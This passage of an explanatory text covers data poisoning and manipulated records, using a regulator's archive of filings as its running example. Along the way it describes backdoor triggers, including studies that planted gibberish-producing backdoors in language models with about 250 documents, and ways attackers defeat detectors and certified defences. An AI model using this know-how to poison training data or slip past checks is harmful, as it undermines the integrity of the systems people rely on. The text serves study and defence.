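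Better features would not necessarily help. Even if they identified the sector's 600 breaches perfectly, five out of six of those filings would still be labelled "compliant". A model that learned this proportion would have a loss of 0.18 on each false label and 1.79 on each truthful one, so a method that removes high-loss examples would remove the truthful labels first. A method that compares neighbours would also go wrong, because most of the neighbours of a correctly labelled breach would have false labels.

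A regulator could avoid some of this damage by never discarding a breach that an inspector has confirmed. Small-loss selection would then apply only to filings labelled "compliant". In the deliberate version, the sector's 700 "compliant" filings have the highest losses in that group. The regulator would have to discard more than 600 of them before the model flagged the sector, although only 500 are falsely labelled.

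Even this fails if the model's inputs show that one parent company owns all the firms behind the concealed breaches, because the company's false labels then have a loss near zero, the lowest in the archive.

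## Poisoning attacks and guarantees against them

Methods that sort clean labels from wrong ones can fail when reporters choose which labels to falsify. Researchers who study data poisoning assume that an attacker chose the false records, and they try to work out how much damage a given number of those records can do. Some of the defences they have developed have proven guarantees.

### Aims and means

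Poisoning attacks have three main aims. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack changes the model's decision on one record or a small group. A backdoor attack plants a trigger, a rare feature that makes the trained model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever it appears. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that backdoors preserve accuracy on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal them.

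Attackers also differ in what they control. Some can falsify labels, while others can alter only the features and must leave the label correct. A reporter is usually in the second position, although one that hides a breach well enough also gets a false label. Some invented examples:

| Aim | With false labels | With altered features and correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy overall | An inspector enters wrong findings across the archive | Compliant firms file meaningless figures, so the features stop predicting breaches |
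| Change one decision | A clerk records one firm's breaches as compliant | Compliant subsidiaries file figures that resemble those of a sister firm in breach |
| Plant a trigger | A clerk marks every filing with a certain code as compliant | Compliant filings carry a code that later appears on a filing with a hidden breach |

The parent company behind the 500 concealed breaches may plant a trigger unintentionally. If the model's inputs include each firm's owner, the parent company's name acts as the trigger. The model then gives next year's filings from that company's firms a low score, while its accuracy on other filings stays the same.

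### How much damage experiments have measured

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) compared label flipping with backdoors on three kinds of model. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM) compute weighted scores much like those supervisors use. The third model, a random forest, combines 100 decision trees. They trained each model on 8,000 small images of either handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

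For label flipping, Khan and Abusager gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they put a small mark on some images and labelled all of those as the same class. The results with 5% of the images poisoned were as follows:

| Images and model | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, flipped labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
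| Digits, linear SVM | 84.0% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 99.6% |
| Digits, random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 83.0% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 96.7% |
| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.7% | 71.5% | 76.2% | 99.3% |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.6% | 99.2% |

With 20% of labels flipped, logistic regression lost about 7 points of accuracy on the digits, while the random forest lost less than one. The forest was no safer than logistic regression against the backdoor, and its accuracy on unmarked images did not reveal the attack.

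Khan and Abusager ran each condition once, with 2,000 test images, so small differences may be due to chance. For example, on clothing images the SVM did slightly better with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%. The flips were also random, so they represent label noise rather than an attacker who picks the most damaging records.

Records chosen by an attacker can do much more harm to the same kind of model. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) considers an attacker who adds records designed to make the model fit the clean data as badly as possible. It measures the damage with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth. The average coefficient fell close to zero once the attacker's budget reached 10% on one dataset and 15% on another. On a third dataset, average accuracy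 dropped only slightly. The attacker could combine features in ways that never occur in clean data, which may have made the false records more influential. A regulator could presumably limit this by rejecting implausible filings.

The experiment closest to a monitoring model comes from *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), which simulated attacks on bank fraud detectors using two sets of real transactions with artificial frauds added. The bank assigns the labels, so the attacker cannot change them. But when the detector misses a fraud, the payment enters the next training set as legitimate, just as a filing that escapes inspection enters the archive as compliant.

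An attacker with full knowledge of the detector went unnoticed and stole up to a million euros from thirty customers. When the attacker had partial knowledge or none, the detector caught the attack 55% to 91% of the time, but often too late. Some attacks lasted a couple of months, and the average amount stolen ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000, depending on the set-up.

Looking for unusual records didn't help much, because the false payments imitated each customer's normal spending. Paladini and colleagues had more success adding correctly labelled artificial frauds to the training data. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the theft completely and otherwise usually cut the average loss by 32% to 96%. One type of detector improved less and sometimes got worse. The defence also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, which for a regulator would mean more wasted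 inspections.

### When the number of false records matters more than their share

Contaminating 0.001% of the training data can be more than enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and larger models trained on more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish.

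With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples). Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Anthropic cautions that the main experiment used a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

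A plausible explanation is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence against what the poisoned ones teach. The same can happen with filings. Suppose a monitoring model estimates each parent company's breach rate from its past labels. To avoid rash conclusions about companies with few filings, it also counts 50 imaginary filings at the high-risk sector's true breach rate of 75%. After n concealed breaches and no recorded ones, the estimate is

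37.5 / (50 + n)

This falls below one half at n = 26. The formula does not depend on the size of the archive, so 26 concealed filings are enough whether the regulator holds ten thousand filings or ten million.

The share of false labels matters when honest records affect the same prediction. The sector model flags nobody because 500 of the sector's 800 filings have false labels. If the regulator added just over 1,200 truthfully labelled filings from the sector, the recorded breach rate would rise above one half, and the model would flag the sector again.

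Some attacks on language models also depend on the share of training data that is poisoned. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes one in which 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A model's overall quality seems to depend on the share too. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with a controlled share ε of corrupted data and found that the models' errors on clean text rose roughly in proportion to ε^a, where a depended on model size and training length. They also proved that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε, the exponent is normally 2, so halving the share cuts the damage to a quarter. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples that carry a lot of information.

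### Medians, trimmed means and clipping

Li and colleagues divide defences into those that act before, during and after training. Most defences with proven guarantees act during training, and the simplest come from statistics. These assume a limit on the contamination fraction ε and bound the resulting error.

Suppose a regulator estimates the typical injury rate in a sector from firms' own reports. A single false figure can move the mean by any amount, but it can shift the median by at most one place in the sorted list. If false values replace a share ε of the reports, the median stays between the (50 − 100ε)th and (50 + 100ε)th percentiles of the true values. If 5% of the reports are false, for example, it stays between the 45th and 55th percentiles. This guarantee holds only while fewer than half of the reports are false.

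A trimmed mean discards at least a share ε of the values at each end and averages the rest. The attacker controls at most a share ε of the values, so trimming removes every false value that lies beyond all the honest ones. Any false value that remains is within the honest range, which limits its effect on the average.

Clipping keeps every record but lowers values above a ceiling τ to τ. Halder and colleagues' results show how to set τ. Lowering it distorts honest extreme values more but limits the influence of each false value. If the share of honest values above u falls like u^(−q), the distortion is of order τ^(−(q−1)), and a share ε of false values can add about ετ to the error. The two terms balance at τ = ε^(−1/q), which leaves an error of order ε^(1 − 1/q). If q is 2, cutting ε to a quarter of its value only halves the error.

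In each case, ε is the share of false records in the group that the regulator averages. In the deliberate version of the filings example, ε is 5% for the whole archive but 62.5% for the high-risk sector. If those 500 false filings also understated injuries, the sector's median injury rate would come from a false report.

Medians and trimming are also unsuitable for labels with only two values. The median label is "compliant" in any archive where recorded breaches are a minority. If the regulator coded breaches as 1 and compliant filings as 0, trimming the top 5% would delete all 500 recorded breaches.

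### Filtering by gradients

Training a model also depends on an average. For each record, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which shows how the loss on that record changes with each of the model's weights. The algorithm then adjusts the weights according to the average gradient, so an attacker who shifts this average can steer the model.

Sever, a method that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019, looks for records that could cause such a shift. It trains a model, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and discards the records whose gradients lie furthest out along that direction. It then repeats the process on the remaining records.

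This works because a small group of records cannot shift the average far without standing out. If a share ε of the records moves the average gradient by a distance s, those records must lie about s/ε from the rest. They then add about

ε × (s/ε)² = s²/ε

to the variance in that direction. With 5% of records false, moving the average by one standard deviation of the honest gradients adds about 20 times the honest variance. If no direction has a variance much above the honest level σ², the shift can be no more than about σ√ε, or 0.22σ at 5%.

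Levine and Feizi (2020) note in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that Sever's proof relies on assumptions about the clean data, and that it limits how far the trained model can move but does not cover any particular decision. This can leave a small group unprotected. For example, a model might have one weight for the high-risk sector and another for all other filings. In the deliberate version, its gradients vary most along the second weight, and the 400 recorded breaches outside the sector lie furthest out, so Sever would discard them first, although all are truthful. The sector is only 8% of the archive, so even a large error there has a limited effect on the overall average.

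### Adding random flips to hide the chosen ones

A certificate proves that a single prediction cannot change unless someone alters more than a stated number of training records. Randomised smoothing, which Rosenfeld and colleagues applied to flipped labels in 2020, produces certificates by adding noise. In principle, the regulator makes many copies of the archive, flips each label with a fixed probability, trains a model on each copy and takes the majority prediction.

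Suppose each label flips with probability 0.4 and keeps its value with probability 0.6. If an attacker changes one original label, any given noisy copy of the labels becomes at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as before. Changing r labels makes it at most 1.5^r times as likely. If 0.1% of the copies lead to the minority answer, changing 15 labels can raise this share to at most 44%, so the majority answer stays the same. With 16 changed labels, the bound exceeds 50% and the majority answer is no longer guaranteed.

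More noise gives a larger certificate but makes the models less accurate. Lowering the flip probability to 10% raises the factor from 1.5 to 9, so the same 0.1% would certify the decision against only two altered labels. Exact calculations can give larger certificates than this simple bound.

Training thousands of models would be slow, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear models, for which they could calculate the result directly. According to Levine and Feizi, the method certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 flipped labels out of 50,000. On MNIST, its accuracy was below 60%.

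The certificate also assumes that every feature is truthful. It might suit a regulator worried about careless or corrupt inspectors, but it wouldn't cover a false account like Cruise's crash report.

### Separate models that vote

Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), defends against false features as well as false labels. It divides the archive into k partitions and trains a separate model on each. A fixed rule assigns each record to a partition based only on that record's contents. The models then vote, and the majority answer is the decision.

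A false record in one partition can affect only the model trained on that partition. At worst, that model switches from the winning side to the losing side, which narrows the gap by two votes. Suppose 100 models vote 71 to 29 to inspect a firm. If an attacker alters 20 partitions, the result is at worst 51 to 49, and the decision stands. With 21 altered partitions it could be 50 to 50, so the outcome depends on how the regulator breaks ties. For n₁ votes against n₂, the formula is

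certificate = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 0 if a tie would leave the decision unchanged and 1 if it would not. Here the certificate is 21 if ties favour inspection and 20 if they don't.

This proof holds even if the attacker knows the archive, the assignment rule and the training method, but it requires that the same records always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi achieve this by sorting the records before training and fixing the random numbers that the training algorithm uses. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the vote protects against backdoors as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained without poisoned data.

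The regulator can calculate the certificate from the archive as it stands, without a clean copy. If the vote is 71 to 29 and false records affect at most 20 partitions, a clean archive would have produced the same decision. That decision could still be wrong, because even a clean archive may contain too little information.

Adding or removing a record affects one partition, but altering a record can affect two, because the new contents may move it to a different partition. A certificate of 20 therefore covers 20 added or removed records but just 10 altered ones, unless the assignment rule uses only fields that the attacker can't change.

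### Counting reporters instead of records

Levine and Feizi allow any fixed rule that depends only on the record, so a regulator could assign filings to partitions by the reporter's licence number alone. All of a reporter's filings then go to the same partition, so falsifying or omitting any number of them affects only one vote. By the same proof, a vote of 71 to 29 is safe against any falsehoods by 20 reporters.

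If each record is assigned to a partition separately, the 500 concealed breaches would be spread across the 100 partitions, about five in each, and nearly every model would train on some of them. If one parent company owns all the firms behind those filings and the rule assigns records by parent company, all 500 would go to one partition and could change at most one vote.

This rule also stops the parent company from benefiting from its own clean record. The other 99 models were trained without the company's data, so their predictions for its filings depend on other features. In the earlier example, the rest of the sector had 300 filings and 100 correctly recorded breaches, so these models would give the company's filings a breach probability of about 33% instead of nearly zero. A regulator who flags only filings with a probability above one half would still not flag them, but one who inspects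 everything above 20% would now inspect them.

The 99 partitions would hold about three of those 300 filings each, which is too few to estimate a breach rate. With ten partitions, the nine unaffected ones would hold about 33 each. If all nine voted for inspection and the tenth voted against it, the certificate would cover four reporters, or three if ties go against inspection.

The rule needs an identifier that the reporter can't choose or multiply. Otherwise a firm could register several subsidiaries and influence several votes. Grouping filings by reporter also makes the partitions uneven, since a large company may file hundreds of times as often as a small one. Levine and Feizi prefer partitions of roughly equal size.

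### The price in accuracy

Every additional partition leaves less data for each model. Levine and Feizi measured the cost on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. In their results, the certificate is the number of added or removed images against which at least half of the test images remained provably correct:

| Dataset | Partitions | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certificate |
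|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Voting recovers much of the accuracy that the individual models lose, especially on an easy task like MNIST. On the harder tasks, adding partitions reduced protection because poorly trained models disagree and the votes become close. This happened even though the certificate's upper limit, half the number of partitions, rises as partitions are added.

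If the regulator trusts the features and doubts only the labels, the models can all learn from the features of the whole archive. In Levine and Feizi's version, 1,000 partitions gave 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a certificate of 392 flipped labels. Few regulators could trust the features this much, since reporters write most of them.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees from the same data by using each record in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that such improvements may have a limit. It proposes that if accurate predictions require n clean records, an archive of N records can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned records. If the conjecture is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. It would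 also mean that if a model needs 1,000 clean filings to learn about the high-risk sector, an archive of 10,000 could tolerate only on the order of ten false filings, far fewer than the 500 in the example.

DPA's certificate is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one false label is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many flips each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3, ties favour the decision, and every model on the winning side needs at least 30 flipped labels to switch. The attacker has to switch three of them, which takes at least 90 flips, so the certificate is 89 labels instead of DPA's two.

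With ten partitions, the newer method certified up to 26.5% more flipped labels for the median CIFAR-10 image than the older method did with 1,000. Its guarantee covers only false labels, and the exact calculation applies to an idealised, infinitely wide neural network. The guarantee again counts records rather than reporters, so if switching a model's vote takes 30 false labels, it offers little protection against a reporter with hundreds of filings in that model's partition.

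### How collusion uses up the certificate

If a decision is certified against 20 falsifying reporters, 21 firms that falsify their filings together can be enough to change it. They have to be in different partitions, since two firms in the same partition can change only one vote. If the assignment rule places reporters in 100 partitions at random, a group of 22 would reach about 20 partitions on average, and a group of 30 about 26. A group that knows the rule could recruit members from the partitions it needs.

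Firms can also reach the certificate's limit without colluding. If 40 reporters use the same faulty filing software, or each decides independently to hide the same kind of breach, the effect on the vote may be the same as if they had colluded. A regulator could assign all customers of one software supplier or one auditor to the same partition. But this makes the partitions more uneven, and each filing can be grouped in only one way, so the regulator has to decide which connection between firms concerns it most.

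Each certificate also considers one decision at a time. Levine and Feizi assume that the attacker can use the full budget separately on every test record. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a collective certificate, in which the attacker has one budget for a whole group of decisions. It gives the share of those decisions that would remain correct under the worst attack. For a regulator with a list of 200 firms to inspect, this would show how much of the list colluding reporters could change at once, which may be much less than the separate certificates suggest.

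A badly corrupted archive can still produce a large certificate. Suppose 500 separate reporters in the high-risk sector each concealed one breach, and the regulator trains 100 models, each of which flags the sector if more than half of the sector's filings in its partition are recorded as breaches. Each partition holds about eight filings from the sector, with one recorded breach. The models would vote about 100 to 0 against flagging the sector, which gives a certificate of at least 49 reporters. If the reporters had concealed nothing, about 89 of the 100 models would have flagged it.

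## Finding manipulated records from the data and the model

A certificate shows how many false records a decision can withstand, but not which records are false. Many detectors flag suspicious records using only the archive and, usually, a model trained on it.

| Detector | What goes in | What it computes | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | Labels, and predictions for records the model did not train on | Which labels contradict a confident prediction | Labels that don't fit the features |
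| Nearest neighbours | Features and labels | Whether most similar records have a different label | Isolated false labels |
| Influence scores | A trained model and its gradients | How strongly each record affects the model | Records that pull the model away from the others |
| Spectral tests | Features, or a network's internal version of them | How far each record lies along the direction of greatest variation | Groups of false records with a shared, unusual pattern |
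| Digit tests | Many figures from one reporter | How often each digit comes first | Invented figures |
| Threshold tests | Many reports of a figure that has a legal limit | Whether the number of reports changes suddenly at the limit | Figures moved just across the limit |

Digit and threshold tests can show that a set of reports probably contains false figures, but they don't identify the individual reports.

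### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) compares each label with the prediction of a model trained without that record. A regulator can get such predictions for a whole archive by splitting it into four parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other three.

A prediction is confident if it reaches the threshold for its class. The threshold for "breach" is the average predicted chance of a breach among filings recorded as breaches, and the threshold for "compliant" works the same way. Eight invented filings show the procedure:

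| Filing | Recorded label | Predicted chance of a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Breach | 90% | Label confirmed |
| B | Breach | 80% | Label confirmed |
| C | Breach | 10% | Flagged |
| D | Compliant | 70% | Flagged |
| E | Compliant | 40% | Not counted |
| F | Compliant | 20% | Label confirmed |
| G | Compliant | 10% | Label confirmed |
| H | Compliant | 10% | Label confirmed |

The breach threshold is 60%, the average for A, B and C. The other five filings have an average chance of being compliant of 70%, which is the compliant threshold. Filing D has a 70% chance of being a breach, so it passes the breach threshold despite its "compliant" label. Filing E passes neither threshold. The results go into a count matrix:

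| Recorded label | Probably a breach | Probably compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 2 | 1 |
| Compliant | 1 | 3 |

The second row sums to four, but five filings have that label, so the method scales its entries to 1.25 and 3.75. It then estimates 3.25 true breaches, of which 1.25, or 38%, have the wrong label. The method therefore estimates error rates without any verified records, but it has to assume class-conditional noise.

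When Northcutt and colleagues added such noise to 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, confident learning found 86% to 88% of the errors, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. It can do much worse on errors that were not added deliberately. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reviewed 40,000 pages in a collection of scanned documents and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of them. With its default settings, confident learning found less than a quarter of these labels and underestimated the error rate by a factor of two to six.

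In the deliberate version of the 10,000 filings, a model that uses only the sector predicts a 12.5% chance of a breach in the high-risk sector and 4.3% elsewhere. Every filing in that sector therefore passes the 6.0% threshold for "breach", and every other filing passes the 95.1% threshold for "compliant". The method flags the sector's 700 "compliant" filings, including all 500 false ones, and the 400 filings elsewhere that are truthfully labelled "breach". Of these 1,100 flags, 45% are correct.

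This result is mostly luck, because with only two groups, each threshold falls between their rates, and the method treats the group with the higher recorded rate as all breaches and the other as all compliant. If reporters had concealed 566 breaches, enough to push the sector's recorded rate below the rate elsewhere, the method would have flagged 8,834 filings, all with truthful labels.

The method also fails if one parent company is responsible for the concealed breaches and the model's inputs identify that company. It then flags none of the company's 500 filings and flags 600 others, and again every flagged label is truthful.

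### Disagreement with the neighbours

The nearest-neighbour detector in Ali, Kang and Seneviratne's *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) flags a record if its label differs from the majority label among the 15 most similar records. A related detector, label propagation, links similar records in a network and spreads labels along the links. It treats a record as suspicious if the labels arriving from its neighbours outweigh its own.

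A single false label among correctly labelled neighbours is easy to find this way. But in the deliberate version, seven of every eight filings in the high-risk sector are labelled "compliant", so about 13 of the 15 neighbours of a correct "breach" label will be labelled "compliant". The chance that a majority of the 15 are labelled "breach" is about 1 in 6,000, so the detector will almost certainly flag all 100 correct "breach" labels in the sector. It will miss the 500 false labels because they match most of their neighbours.

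Even features that perfectly separated breaches from compliant filings would not help the detector, because most of the sector's breaches have false labels. If reporters had concealed only 100 of the 600 breaches, such features would let the detector flag those 100 without flagging the truthful labels. The result depends on whether most similar breaches are honestly labelled, which a regulator cannot tell from the archive.

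Ali and colleagues combined eight detectors and adjusted their weights to suit each dataset. On average, the combination did about as well as confident learning alone. They created their test errors by relabelling the records on which a simple model was least confident, but manipulated filings may not be borderline cases.

### Influence scores and spectral tests

An influence score estimates how the model would change if one record were missing. Its simplest form, self-influence, measures how much a record's presence in the training set lowers the model's loss on that same record. If g is the record's gradient and H is a matrix describing how the total loss curves as the weights change, the score is approximately

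self-influence = gᵀH⁻¹g

A high score means that the model could not have predicted the record well from the others. In the sector model, the size of the gradient is the gap between the prediction and the label. The gap is 0.875 for a truthful breach label in the high-risk sector and 0.125 for a false "compliant" label. Since the score depends on the square of the gap, the truthful labels score 49 times as high as the false ones.

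Influence scores are more useful if the regulator has a verified record. Suppose an inspection confirms a breach in the sector that the model rated low risk. The regulator can then calculate which training records lowered that rating most. In the sector model, these are the 700 filings labelled "compliant", of which 500 (71%) are false.

Without verified records, it may not be clear whether a high or a low score is suspicious. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) treated low self-influence scores as suspicious, because models fit backdoor records easily, and used the scores to pick 100 images that should be clean from an attacked class. Under a label-flipping attack, 72.0% of the picks were clean, compared with 83.3% for a random choice. The images with flipped labels were hard to fit, so they had high scores and the method tended to pick them.

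Spectral tests work like the gradient filter described earlier, but they compare the features of records with the same label, or a network's internal representation of those features. The 500 concealed breaches are 5.3% of filings labelled "compliant". If their features lie five standard deviations from the honest ones in some direction, they more than double the variance in that direction. At one standard deviation, they increase the variance by only 5%, which is easy to miss. A large honest company with unusual accounts could also stand out.

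The results depend heavily on the attack. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a spectral defence called SPECTRE, which first rescales the data using estimates that outliers cannot easily distort. It cut the success rate of one backdoor attack from 91.2% to 12.4%, but that of another only from 89.7% to 89.6%.

### Digits that look invented

Invented figures can have unusual digits. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, low first digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that start with the digit d as

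share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 in 30.1% of figures, 2 in 17.6% and 9 in only 4.6%. People who make up figures tend to spread the first digits more evenly. The usual test compares the observed count O of each digit with the expected count E and adds up (O − E)²/E over the nine digits. For genuine figures that follow the law, the total averages 8 and exceeds 15.5 only about 5% of the time.

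If a firm invents 100 figures and uses all nine first digits equally often on average, the statistic averages about 51, so the test would nearly always catch it. If only five of the 100 figures are invented, the average is 8.3, which is almost the same as for honest reporting. The signal grows with the square of the invented share, so the test is unlikely to catch a firm that falsifies only a few important figures.

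Benford's law also holds in any unit of measurement, so if a firm halves every injury cost it reports, the digits still follow the law, just as they would after a change of currency. Omissions like the one in Cruise's crash report usually leave no trace either.

Honest figures can fail the test as well. If every site in a sector has between 20 and 60 workers, no staffing figure will start with 1. A regulator would need to check that honest reports of the same kind follow Benford's law before using the test to accuse anyone.

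### Reports bunched below a threshold

Threshold tests can reveal whether reporters are moving figures just far enough to avoid a consequence. Suppose 120 firms report an injury rate just below an inspection cut-off and 80 report one just above it. If honest rates vary smoothly, about 100 firms should fall on each side, so roughly 20 have probably moved their figures. An imbalance this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

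In 2008, McCrary proposed a formal version of this test. It sorts the figures into narrow bins and fits a smooth curve on each side of the limit. It then compares the heights at which the two curves reach the limit:

θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

In the example, θ is ln 80 − ln 120, or −0.41. A clearly negative value suggests that reporters moved figures down.

*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) applied the test to air pollution readings from Chinese cities. The central government assessed local officials on the number of "blue-sky days", when a pollution index stayed below 100. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automated monitoring got the full 20 points for air quality if more than 85% of its days were blue-sky days. The cities reported their own readings, so an official with a reading just over the limit had a reason to lower it.

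Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily pollution readings for 2001 to 2010. For PM10, the small particles responsible for about 74% of the days that missed the standard, 61 of 111 cities had significantly more readings just below the limit than just above it. Chance alone would produce about six such cities. The same test found almost no such excess at two artificial limits, where cities had nothing to gain.

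They tested pollutant concentrations instead of the published index because the density of index values can jump even if every city reports honestly. For sulphur dioxide, the formula that converts concentrations into index points changes at an index value of 100. Honestly reported values would therefore be three times as dense just above 100 as just below it, which could hide manipulation. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, an earlier study of 37 cities, had used the index itself and found a significant jump at the threshold.

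A city can also earn blue-sky days by closing factories when pollution is high. Ghanem and Zhang do not count this as manipulation because the air gets cleaner. They argue that closures would produce more days below the limit but no sudden jump at the limit, since no city controls its air precisely enough to keep pollution just below it. This seems plausible for a city's average over many sources and monitoring stations, but less so for a single factory that can measure and adjust its own emissions.

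The test also misses some kinds of manipulation. If a city subtracted the same amount from every reading, the whole curve would shift without a jump, and only outside measurements would reveal it. Injury rates pose a different problem because they are not smooth. At a site with 20 full-time workers, a single serious case raises the rate from zero to 5 per 100, so small sites can cluster at certain values even when they report honestly.

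*A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that 4% to 16.8% of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year were false, or about 208 days over the decade. For the other cities that reported throughout, the estimates averaged about 94 days. A model trained on these data still could not identify which days to correct, and in most of those years at least five out of six of Beijing's blue-sky days were probably genuine.

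### How often an accusation is right

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false accusations when manipulation is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of manipulated records and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If a share π of all records is manipulated, the share of its accusations that are correct is

precision = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.05(1 − π))

| Manipulated records out of 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Accusations that are right |
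|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 50 | 45 | about 498 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in both rows. For 90% of its flags to be correct in the second row, it could wrongly flag only about one honest record in 2,000.

*An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) shows this effect in a test of Cleanlab, the software that implements confident learning. On photographs in 100 categories, Cleanlab found 83% to 86% of the wrong labels, however many there were. But only 25% of its flags were right when 5% of labels were wrong, compared with 73% when 40% were wrong. Its flags were right more often in the second case even though, as these figures imply, it flagged a larger share of the correct labels (about 21%, up from 13%).

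Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the regulator does with the list. In the second row, random inspections would find a manipulated record 0.5% of the time, so inspecting records from the list is about 17 times as productive. If the regulator used the same list to fine firms, or to delete records automatically before training, it would make eleven wrongful fines or deletions for every correct one.

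Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their mistakes were independent, but detectors that learn from the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. Two independent detectors would both flag 81% of the manipulated records and 0.25% of the rest, which would raise the precision in the second row from 8% to 62%. In the deliberate version of the filings example, however, nearest neighbours and self-influence both wrongly flag the 100 truthful breach labels in the high-risk sector.

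### Human inspectors and trusted sets

A regulator could ask people to check the records instead. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each of 16 attacks. Each expert inspected 1,000 small images, 10% of which were poisoned. They caught about 92% of images with flipped labels, but under 14% of those in which the attacker had changed only the features. Random guessing would have caught about 10%. Across all attacks, the experts also flagged 9% of clean images.

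The experts could only look at each image and its label. A regulatory inspector can visit the site or demand invoices, so would probably do better. But a desk reviewer who only reads filings is in much the same position as the experts.

Many defences against poisoning need a trusted set, a small group of records that the developers believe to be clean. Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when a few poisoned records get into it. With a clean trusted set, one defence cut a backdoor's success rate from 97.4% to 12.6%. With eight poisoned images among 1,000 trusted ones, the success rate after the same defence was 81.8%. A poison detector that had caught nearly every poisoned image caught only 3% after one entered its trusted set of 100.

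They conclude that defences deteriorate dramatically when less than 1% of the trusted set is poisoned, but only one of the five defences they tested failed at a contamination below 1%. Two more failed at exactly 1%. They tested the other two at 3% and 20%, and the defence tested at 20% still helped.

Meta-Sift searches for a clean subset by splitting the data so that a model trained on one part predicts the other part badly. It selected only clean images under a wide range of attacks, but it assumes that poisoned records look different from the rest and are in the minority. The concealed filings of a single parent company are so easy to predict that Meta-Sift might well select them as clean.

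### Learning from a few known cases

An investigation careful enough to verify clean records will sometimes also confirm a manipulated one. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, uses both kinds of record. In its standard test on CIFAR-10, it has only 22 verified images, consisting of two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images.

Training a classifier on 22 images would fail, so SAGE first trains a network on a different collection, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same kind close together. It then leaves the network unchanged and uses it to compare each unverified image with the 22 verified ones. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and each verified image gets a weight of e^(τ × similarity), where τ controls how much the closest matches count. An image's score is

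score = total weight of verified poisons / total weight of all verified images

SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean images. Each poison then has about 49 times the weight of a clean image, and the score is 0.83. If the similarity to the poisons were only 0.6, the score would be 0.27 and SAGE would keep the image.

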